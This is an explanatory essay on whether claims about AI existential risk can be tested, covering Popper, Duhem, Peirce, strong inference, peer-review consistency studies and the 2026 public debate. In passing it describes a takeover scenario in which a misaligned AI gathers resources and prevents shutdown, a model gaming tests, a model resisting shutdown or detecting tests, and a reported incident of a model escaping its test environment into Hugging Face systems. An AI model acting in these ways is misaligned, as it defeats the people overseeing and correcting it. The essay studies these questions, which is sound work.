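# Testable hypotheses in science, and whether claims about AI risk can be tested

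## The dispute over whether AI risk claims are testable

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question of fact, made before anyone knows whether it is true. A prediction is something we should observe if the hypothesis is true, and a test checks whether we do. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure, patients who take it should end up with lower readings than similar patients who do not, and a trial can show whether they do. A hypothesis is testable if some possible observation would count against it.

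Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world's affairs away from people. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety asked world leaders to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature. Critics reply that the warning is not a scientific claim, because nobody can test it until the systems in question exist, while defenders think the critics are asking for the wrong test.

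### The argument for catastrophe

A few terms come up constantly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the variation matters here, since nobody can check a prediction about AGI without agreeing on what would count as AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. (A world in which people survive, but never again have a say in what happens to them, would qualify.)

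The argument is that companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue what its developers intended, because training rewards behaviour that looks right, and many different goals can produce that behaviour. A system with some other goal would have reason to gather resources and keep people from shutting it down, since both help with almost any goal. If the system were far more capable than people, they could not stop it, and the result could be extinction or a permanent loss of control.

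Some claims in the argument for AI risk are easier to test than others. Anyone can observe whether AI is becoming more capable, but it is much harder to investigate whether people could stop a superintelligence. Someone who calls "the argument" untestable may have only the latter claim in mind.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that people who disagree about existential risk from AI mostly disagree about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The study used a set of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews with scientists and technologists on the Lex Fridman podcast. It identified 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and compared pessimistic and optimistic arguments in pairs.

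Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology similarly. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and adds that people could not correct an existential mistake. They therefore disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues do not try to judge who is right. But evidence can in principle settle forecasts and causal claims, so it matters a great deal whether such evidence can be obtained.

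### Three different complaints

Critics who call the argument untestable may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

One complaint is that claims about the risk from AGI cannot be tested before AGI exists. Until someone builds it, there is nothing to observe, and if the claims are true, there may be nobody alive afterwards to report the result.

The best-known version of the objection that AI risk claims are untestable comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and asked them what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He wrote that these questions go mostly unanswered, apart from the retort "You can't prove it won't happen!" He asked because some of the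 people he was answering wanted a ban on AI development, and some even supported air strikes on data centres, on the ground that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. It is reasonable to expect a stronger argument from someone who proposes such drastic measures.

His questions differ, though, in when they could be answered. We may not know what would falsify a claim about AGI until AGI arrives, but we could have a good answer years earlier about which warning signs would help us recognise a danger zone.

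Andreessen's demand for testability also applies to his own view. He holds that AI has no goals and will not come to want anything, because it is not alive. If "goal" means something that only living things can have, no observation of a machine could count against his view. If it means a tendency to steer towards some outcome and work around obstacles, both his claim and its opposite are testable.

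Some critics accept that nobody can observe an AI catastrophe in advance, but object that the theory predicting it makes no testable claims about existing systems. Many sciences deal with events that nobody can stage. Astronomers cannot make a star collapse, but their theory of collapse has consequences for the stars they can see now, and those consequences could turn out to be false. If a believer in AI catastrophe takes a badly behaved chatbot as confirmation, and a well-behaved one as a sign that the system is still too weak to misbehave or is hiding its intentions, then nothing a chatbot does can count as evidence for or against the belief. The AI start-up Mechanize makes this objection in an essay.

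Defenders of AI risk claims can answer the complaint that they lack testable predictions by producing some, while the complaint that testing must wait for AGI has no such obvious remedy. Whether they have produced any good predictions is a question about their record, not about whether the claims are testable in principle.

The remaining objection is to the probabilities that people who warn of catastrophe often attach to it. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, say these probabilities don't come from any method, such as counting past cases or using a model that someone has checked. This objection is separate from the question of testability, because people can derive and test predictions from a hypothesis even if the probability assigned to it is worthless or no one has assigned one.

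### What a review of 81 papers found

The most systematic case that the academic literature has a problem here comes from a review by Bareis and colleagues, who work in technology assessment and the social study of technology. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 records, 45 of them duplicates. They read the other 188 abstracts, kept 110 papers for close reading, and then dropped 29 that did not fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a coding sheet that covered how the papers define AI and connect it to existential risk, how they handle time and probability, and what they say about the chips, money, institutions and politics on which any future AI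 would depend.

The reviewers found almost nothing on the last point. The papers mostly treat AI as something that grows more capable by itself. The reviewers found AGI "notoriously ill-defined", and a considerable share of the papers treat consciousness or sentience as part of what makes AI dangerous, though nobody knows how to detect either in a machine. They also found the literature unclear about which warning signs to watch for, so their reading of the papers supports the complaint about earlier systems.

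Probabilities were common in the papers reviewed. The reviewers cite one paper that puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another in which the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI could fall to about 0.05% if developers build on language models. A third concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. These claims concern different questions, so they do not strictly contradict one another. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make the claims seem precise and turn authors into "experts" on a future that no one can calculate.

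In their section on method, the reviewers write that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and that scholars can only judge how plausible they are. Critics will most want to quote this sentence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers use it to explain why they chose to examine background assumptions. They did not check which claims in the 81 papers an observation could count against, so they cannot have found that no claim was testable.

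A paper by one critic of AI risk claims suggests that some of them can be tested. The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the idea that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate, citing slowing progress in computer hardware and falling returns to research effort. He wrote that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. His observations may no longer hold, but he was checking one step of the argument for catastrophe against data.

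The review also has limits. The reviewers report their findings in words like "many" and "a considerable proportion", without saying how many papers support each finding. They acknowledge that indexed journals leave out part of the field, and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Much of the experimental work on misalignment appears in preprints and company reports, which a search of indexed journals would largely miss, and the review excludes anything published after September 2024. It still shows that, as of that date, a reader who searched the indexed journals for a clear definition of AGI and a list of warning signs would have found little.

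### The argument of September 2026

The dispute has also spread beyond academic journals. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on the social platform X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on preventing misalignment) at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan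 for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon had made two kinds of claim. He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about what certain people think, so anyone can check it by asking them, and Hubinger's post was evidence for it. Coxon also told the BBC that, without a slowdown, there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". LaBossiere (2026), a philosopher, quotes this remark in *Will AI Kill Us All?*. It is hard to say what observation would show the remark to be mistaken, because it gives no date or numerical probability.

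The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within two days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thought Coxon was well placed to report on opinion inside the companies, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon. His main point was that even a superintelligence with a motive would still have to find a way to kill everyone, and he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp work through that step carefully. The best attempt he knew of was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he found that part of it weak. His complaint is about a gap in the argument rather than testability, but the gap matters for testing because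 no one can derive predictions from a step that has not been spelled out.

Others objected to the 10% figure itself. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that no one had asked Hubinger how he arrived at it, and wrote that it "seems plucked out of thin air". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger's post did not explain how he derived the figure. That is a good reason to give the figure little weight, but not a reason to think the true risk is lower, since an unexplained estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

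Ball also disputed Coxon's evidence. When CNN asked how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to an incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model undergoing a security test got out of its closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball thought this was a weak answer. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI's poor security. She said the company had turned off the usual safeguards, its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and staff could have switched it off at any time had they been watching. Both explanations could be true, but Coxon and Ball were arguing over the behaviour of an existing system, so their dispute did not have to wait for AGI.

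The dispute continued into the autumn and moved away from evidence. By October, Ball had concluded in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument was about the framing, not the probabilities, and he blamed the industry for setting the terms of debate. The same week, Alexander (2026) published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* in reply to Pinker, a psychologist who had declined a public debate and listed his reasons for thinking AI is less dangerous than people fear.

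### The defenders' first reply

People who take AI risk seriously usually begin by distinguishing "untested" from "untestable". Every hypothesis starts out untested, because someone has to state it before anyone can work out what follows from it. If scientists considered only ideas that had already been tested, they would have nothing to test.

They add that nobody should run the most direct test of this hypothesis, which would be to build a superintelligence without knowing how to align it and see what happens. People believe that a nuclear war would be a disaster without needing to see one. The objection to the test rests on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. An experiment that might kill the people running it is a poor way to find out whether their worry was justified. Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues have examined how this problem affects the prospects for getting evidence.

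Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that a government can set off one bomb in a desert, measure the blast and fallout, and infer what hundreds of bombs would do to cities. No comparable test exists for superintelligence. The defenders soundly explain why the direct test has not been done and should not be, but their explanation is not a reason to believe the hypothesis. They still have to say which smaller, safer observations could replace the direct test.

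## Producing hypotheses, and what publication and peer review add

Proposing a hypothesis is a different job from checking it, and somebody has to do it before anyone can look for safer observations. Philosophers explicitly separated the two jobs in the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. People who argue about AI risk often confuse them. Some critics point out that the claims developed on web forums, as if that showed they were false, and some believers treat a vivid account of how a catastrophe could happen as evidence that one will.

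### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the two jobs their usual names in 1938. The "context of discovery" covers whatever led someone to an idea, and the "context of justification" covers the reasons for accepting it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, explains that Reichenbach wanted to distinguish how a theory actually develops from a rational reconstruction of it. *The Fall of Reichenbach* quotes the passage in which he assigned discovery to psychology and only justification to the logic of science.

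The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it correctly predicted how many variants of benzene they would find, and they would have been just as right to accept it wherever he had got the idea. Likewise, a claim about AI is no better or worse for having started in a blog comment.

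The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that logic had something to contribute before the testing starts. He described a form of reasoning that he called abduction:

1. We observe something surprising, C.
2. If A were true, C would be no surprise.
3. So we have some reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose an AI model writes a program that passes every test its developers set but does not work. We would expect this if the model had learned to satisfy tests rather than to write good programs, so we have reason to suspect that it did. But other hypotheses would also explain the result. For example, the model may be honest but mediocre, and the developers may have written bad tests. We cannot choose between these hypotheses by this argument alone.

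Harry Frankfurt raised a problem with this in 1958, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* describes. A already appears in the second line, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand. Abduction therefore cannot be how people come up with hypotheses. It can still be a way of deciding that a hypothesis deserves attention, and Peirce claimed little more than this. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he said that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the docket, the list of cases waiting for trial.

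### Which hypotheses to test first

There are always more hypotheses than scientists can test. Peirce told his audience that proposals for hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one uses up time, energy and money that could have gone into other ideas. Two years earlier, in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce (1901) had observed that several able people may spend their whole working lives disproving a single hypothesis. He concluded that economy should decide what to test. If a hypothesis takes little time, energy and money to test, that is a reason to test it early, even if it is not very likely, because ruling it out leaves fewer to consider.

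Applied to AI risk, Peirce's advice is a reason to test claims about existing systems first. The claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence would be among the last tested, although it matters more than most of the others. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a forum many AI safety researchers use, one participant warned of the "streetlight effect", in which people study what is easy to test and neglect important questions that are hard to study by experiment. The same participant noted that a commitment to experiment is not enough to determine which hypotheses are worth testing.

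In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued that people with only one hypothesis grow fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and start to pay more attention to facts that suit it. His remedy, the method of multiple working hypotheses, was to consider several explanations from the start. He added that more than one might be true. For example, rivers, ice and movements of the earth's crust could all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes.

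Platt (1964), a biophysicist, turned this attitude into a procedure that he called strong inference:

1. Think of several hypotheses that compete to explain the same thing.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry it out carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide what is left into narrower hypotheses and start again.

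Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork. He wrote that every scientist works this way some of the time, and that the gain comes from doing it every time. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* credits him with the encouraging idea that great science is a skill people can learn. It also names the scientists he took as models, including James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA. Critics have since complained that he idealised the fields he admired.

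Coxon and Ball could have used the procedure in September 2026. One took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of dangerous AI, and the other blamed careless engineers. Platt would have asked for an experiment that could rule out one of these explanations, such as running the same model in a properly sealed environment and recording whether it still looks for a way out.

### Testing too early

Strong inference needs hypotheses clear enough for a result to exclude them. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* that much of psychology lacks such hypotheses. In the 2010s, psychologists learned that many published findings in their field did not hold up when others repeated the studies, and they responded by making tests stricter. Researchers began to preregister their studies, which means announcing the prediction and the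 analysis before collecting data, and journals asked them to justify the number of participants.

The stricter rules revealed that many theories were too vague to guide the design of a test. To choose a sample size, for example, a researcher needs to know roughly how large an effect the theory predicts. Many found that their theory did not tell them, so they filled in the form with a conventional "medium" effect or their software's default setting. The tests had become more rigorous, but Scheel and colleagues argue that the results were still arbitrary because nobody had done the work of connecting the tests to the theories.

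They call that connection the "derivation chain", a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. It includes:

- definitions of the concepts
- valid ways of measuring them
- an account of what causes what
- the conditions under which the theory applies
- auxiliary assumptions, which are claims outside the theory that the test depends on.

Suppose psychologists want to test whether feeling left out makes people more sensitive to pain. They have to assume that their experiment makes people feel left out, and that it does not affect pain in some other way. If they find no effect, the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong.

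Scheel and colleagues describe a case in which it helped to delay testing. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that costly signals between animals are reliable because they are costly. Many biologists found this implausible, and the first mathematical models of the idea did not yield his predictions. After about a decade, some models showed under what conditions the idea made sense, and only then did researchers test it under those conditions. If they had insisted on testing Zahavi's verbal version immediately, they might have rejected an idea that was partly right.

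Claims about AI catastrophe are at a similar stage. Bareis and colleagues found no settled definition of AGI in the literature, and researchers still argue about what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. A critic who demands a decisive test today may therefore be asking for one that could not yet be informative. The undefined terms also give believers a reason to be less confident, because it is hard to assign a probability to a claim that uses them. And "we are not ready to test it" cannot be an excuse forever. Scheel and colleagues ask researchers to find the weakest link in their chain, work on it, and publish that work as research in its own right.

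### What reviewers check

Journals and conferences usually ask other researchers in the field to judge the papers they receive. The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) explained the purpose of this review when they announced their rules for 2027. No one can read everything, so reviewers pick out the findings that deserve broad attention. Their comments improve the work, and their approval helps universities allocate jobs and outsiders decide what to trust. Reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's main claims (correctness) and whether the finding is new and important (significance). The chairs describe correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance as entirely subjective.

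Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. They can notice a badly designed experiment or a gap in a proof, but they do not normally rerun the experiment, so their approval cannot replace a replication or a test that nobody has carried out. Some do not check even the manuscript closely. In 2021, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the best-known machine learning conference, asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers who chose 3, "fairly confident", also declared that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only those who chose 5 declared that they had checked them very carefully.

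NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, chose about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examines the data. The chairs of the 2021 conference ran a larger version, in which the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and compares them with those of 2014.

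| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of split decisions if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figures come from a short calculation. If two committees each accept a share *p* of papers by lot, they disagree about a paper with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% on average, which gives 35.1%. They did better than a lottery, then, by about a third. (The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees split on about 27%.)

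The two sets of committees agreed least about which papers deserved special prominence. They picked 29 and 25 papers, and only three were on both lists. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. When the organisers asked the people in charge of split papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The experiment had a flaw, since some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who had given them higher scores, but its results closely match those of 2014.

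Cortes and Lawrence worked out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as a sum,

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's usual generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper,

and estimated how much each part varied. Once they had removed differences in generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variation. They also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers in the following seven years. Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers they did, so the reviewers seem to have been good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth, as both acknowledge. They also warn against treating agreement as the goal: two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and be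 wrong.

Passing peer review therefore counts modestly in favour of a claim about AI risk, and not having passed it counts modestly against, but neither shows whether anyone has tested the claim.

### Science as a court

Peer review is one of several rules that slow science down, and there is a case for being slow. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court. A juror might reasonably become more suspicious of a defendant who looks shifty or is rumoured to have been somewhere incriminating, but the court makes the juror ignore such things. Scientific rules also exclude some good evidence. A perfectly rational person who weighed everything would reach the truth much sooner, and some far-sighted individuals have done so. But the rules help science produce facts that people with very different starting opinions can all accept. Outsiders can check whether a researcher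 preregistered her study and whether others got the same result more easily than they can check whether she is honest or wise.

Cotra's example of this drawback is Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish scientist who made the first estimate of global warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. She estimates that scientific consensus took about another eighty years, and that the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came ninety-four years after his estimate. She uses his argument, which was speculative at the time, to argue that "speculative" should not mean "obviously wrong".

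The example is less damaging to science than it looks. The rules did not stop Arrhenius from publishing his estimate in a scientific journal. Agreement came slowly because scientists needed measurements that nobody had in 1896. We also remember Arrhenius because he was right. To judge whether the rules do more harm than good, we would have to count the wrong speculations of the 1890s that the same rules stopped people from acting on.

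Cotra accepts much of this. She is very worried about AI, yet she has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because she thinks governments freed from scientific standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. But she fears that AI will advance faster than scientists can reach a consensus. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked slightly more slowly with AI tools from early that year. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to be assigned to work without AI. She does not expect evidence as solid as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer, but she thinks researchers may still agree on enough, in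 time, to justify serious technical standards.

### Research that skips peer review

Much of AI safety research happens outside formal publication and peer review. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people who do it as a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain one another. For example, a student might meet the ideas in a reading group, take a job at an AI company because of them, and keep reading the same forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members may all come to think alike.

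Some of the reasons for working this way are practical. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Other reasons are weaker. When David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

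According to Transformer, researchers who study language in universities complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. The same few funders pay for much of the field, and friends and partners often work in the same offices. Some researchers compare the field to research on ape language fifty years ago, when people who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. People worried about AI could make the same mistake with a chatbot. The companies' own checks on publication may instead lead to the dangers being understated. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to get permission to publish claims about how good AI would become than claims about its dangers.

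A critic who thinks that dangerous AGI is very unlikely in the next decade argues in *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* that funders should spend a few million dollars at most to begin with. The critic wants the money to pay qualified researchers to investigate from scratch whether AGI would be dangerous, without assuming that it would. Their results should meet academic standards and appear in peer-reviewed journals. The critic complains that the community formed its beliefs in informal discussions and then took them straight to the public and to governments.

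Research that leaves the question open is hard to object to, but the critic overstates how far the field has avoided universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about AI risk from Oxford, and Stuart Russell founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley a decade ago. The critic also leaves experiments on misalignment out of the list of evidence. After the NeurIPS results, nobody should expect a journal's approval to settle much. But peer review does guarantee that someone outside the author's circle has been asked to look for mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes to get that benefit by requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge them.

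Defenders of forums say that critics judge forum posts by the wrong standard. In every field, most new ideas take shape in conversation long before there is a paper. A forum makes that conversation public, so a stranger can object within the hour. If researchers had to make every idea rigorous before sharing it, others would wait months to build on it or refute it. A forum post can therefore contain rough guesses, as long as the author labels them as guesses.

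This is a good defence of forums as a place for discovery, but it does not cover ideas that go from a forum to a government without any stricter check. Ahmed and colleagues point out that members of the community now work throughout the technology industry and in policy organisations.

### When a proposal turns into a belief

Peirce thought that people could list a hypothesis for testing without committing to it, but in practice they do not always keep the two separate. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* says its author was giving up on the forum because members treated thought experiments as evidence. The author wrote that Einstein used thought experiments to introduce special relativity, but that real experiments proved him right. Another member replied that nobody picks a hypothesis out of countless possibilities without first judging it more likely than most, so singling one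 out already raises its probability. The author answered that choosing a hypothesis does not change how likely it is.

They were partly arguing about different questions. A doctor who orders a test for a rare disease has usually noticed a symptom. The symptom, not the order, makes the disease more probable. A colleague who sees the order may guess that there was a symptom, but if she already knows about the symptom, she should not count the order as further evidence. People make this double-counting mistake about AI when they hear the same argument from ten friends who all read the same blog and treat it as ten reasons.

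Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, because each detail is one more thing that could turn out false. Yet a more detailed story often feels more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down, and gave a higher figure.

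Suppose a story about AI takeover has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story then has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A takeover could still be more likely than that, because other stories could end in the same way. Critics who ask for details, as Marcus did when he asked how a superintelligence would actually kill everyone, may therefore get a story that is easier to test and more convincing to many readers, but less likely to be true.

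### Papers become cheap

Turning an idea into a respectable paper used to take months of skilled work, which kept most of Peirce's flood of ideas from reaching reviewers. In 2026 AI removed much of this barrier. The chairs of ICLR wrote that AI systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or verify the main claims. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. It now allows each author at most 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review.

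The committee of STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to deal with people using AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new rules. It therefore limited each author to five papers, ended anonymity and made all submissions public. After the November deadline, STOC published a list of 1,665 papers.

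The committee also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct proof could be rejected. The rule makes sense for a conference, where people come to learn from one another, but it tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the result is true.

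AI can help with checking too. In an earlier trial, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors comments on their proofs from a tool based on Google's Gemini before they submitted. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. AI should help most in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof checker can't determine whether an experiment on a chatbot measured deception or only the effect of a confusing prompt. Someone has to go through the derivation chain and test its auxiliary assumptions, which is the slow, laborious work that Peirce was trying to ration.

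## Choosing a standard of testability

Before testing a claim about AI risk, researchers have to decide what would count as a test. Philosophers have proposed several standards, and a claim about AI can meet one and fail another. We can compare them using the takeover claim, which people often put loosely: some AI system will one day permanently take control of the world's affairs away from people.

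### What a claim rules out

Karl Popper was a young man in Vienna after the First World War, when the city was full of ambitious new theories. In *Science as Falsification*, he wrote that he wanted to distinguish a genuinely empirical method from one that appeals to observation but falls short of scientific standards, such as astrology. Astrologers have a huge number of horoscopes and life stories that seem to support their claims, so a large amount of supporting evidence is not enough to make a theory scientific.

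Popper argued that a scientific hypothesis must rule out something we could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, ruled out seeing the stars near the sun in their usual places during an eclipse. When astronomers looked in 1919, they could have seen the stars in those places, but they found them shifted.

Whether a claim rules anything out depends on its logical form. "All ravens are black" rules out white ravens, so a single one would refute it. But "There is a white raven somewhere" rules out nothing, because however many black ravens we have counted, there may be a white one we haven't seen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as another claim of this second kind.

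The takeover claim has the same form as the claim about the white raven. If no AI has taken control by 2400, one could still do so the year after, so no finite search can refute the claim. The opposite claim, that no AI will ever take control, can never be proven for the same reason, but a single takeover would refute it. By Popper's standard, then, only the optimist's claim is a scientific hypothesis.

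This result is odd because the two claims contradict each other, so any evidence for one is evidence against the other, and only the catastrophe itself would refute the optimist's claim. The pessimist can also make their claim refutable by adding a date. "An AI will take control by the end of 2035" would be refuted if no AI had taken control by then.

Popper also allowed that a bare claim that something exists, though untestable on its own, may become testable as part of a larger theory. His example was hafnium, element 72, which chemists had searched for without success until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict its properties. The takeover claim could likewise become testable as part of a theory that described which systems would try to take control and how they would behave beforehand.

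Falsifiability is also too easy to achieve. The claim that AI will kill everyone next Tuesday is falsifiable, but nobody should take it seriously. Popper's standard is also hard to apply to probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover by 2035 at 10% has ruled out neither outcome. Popper suggested that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out. This works for a thousand coin tosses, but not for an event that can happen only once.

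### What to blame when a prediction fails

Popper knew that people can explain away a failed prediction without contradicting themselves, so he added a rule that scientists must not protect their hypotheses from refutation. But sometimes the explanation is correct. *Physical Theory and Experiment*, by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, shows why such explanations are hard to avoid.

Isaac Newton thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Many physicists concluded that light could not consist of projectiles. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, so the experiment showed only that the projectile idea or at least one of these assumptions was false. Duhem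 thought physicists could have built another projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough. In 1905 Einstein reintroduced particles of light, though in a very different theory.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess the cause of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel.

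AI researchers face the same problem as the doctor. Suppose a theory predicts that a certain model will resist when told it is about to be shut down, but the model does nothing. The theory may be wrong, or the model may have misunderstood the message, had no means of resisting, or recognised that it was being tested.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951) went much further and argued that we test the whole of science against experience. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Someone can deny an observation by pleading hallucination, or even by revising the laws of logic.

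Duhem was writing about physics and claimed less than Quine, though philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem-Quine thesis". Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's view does not imply that we can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. There may be no believable adjustment that works.

Duhem and Quine explain why one failed prediction seldom settles whether a hypothesis is false, but they offer no firm rule for when to abandon it. Researchers can still test the other assumptions behind the prediction. They can ask the model to explain what the shutdown message meant, give it an obvious way to resist, and check whether it can tell tests from real use. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by blaming one of these assumptions should be willing to say how to check it.

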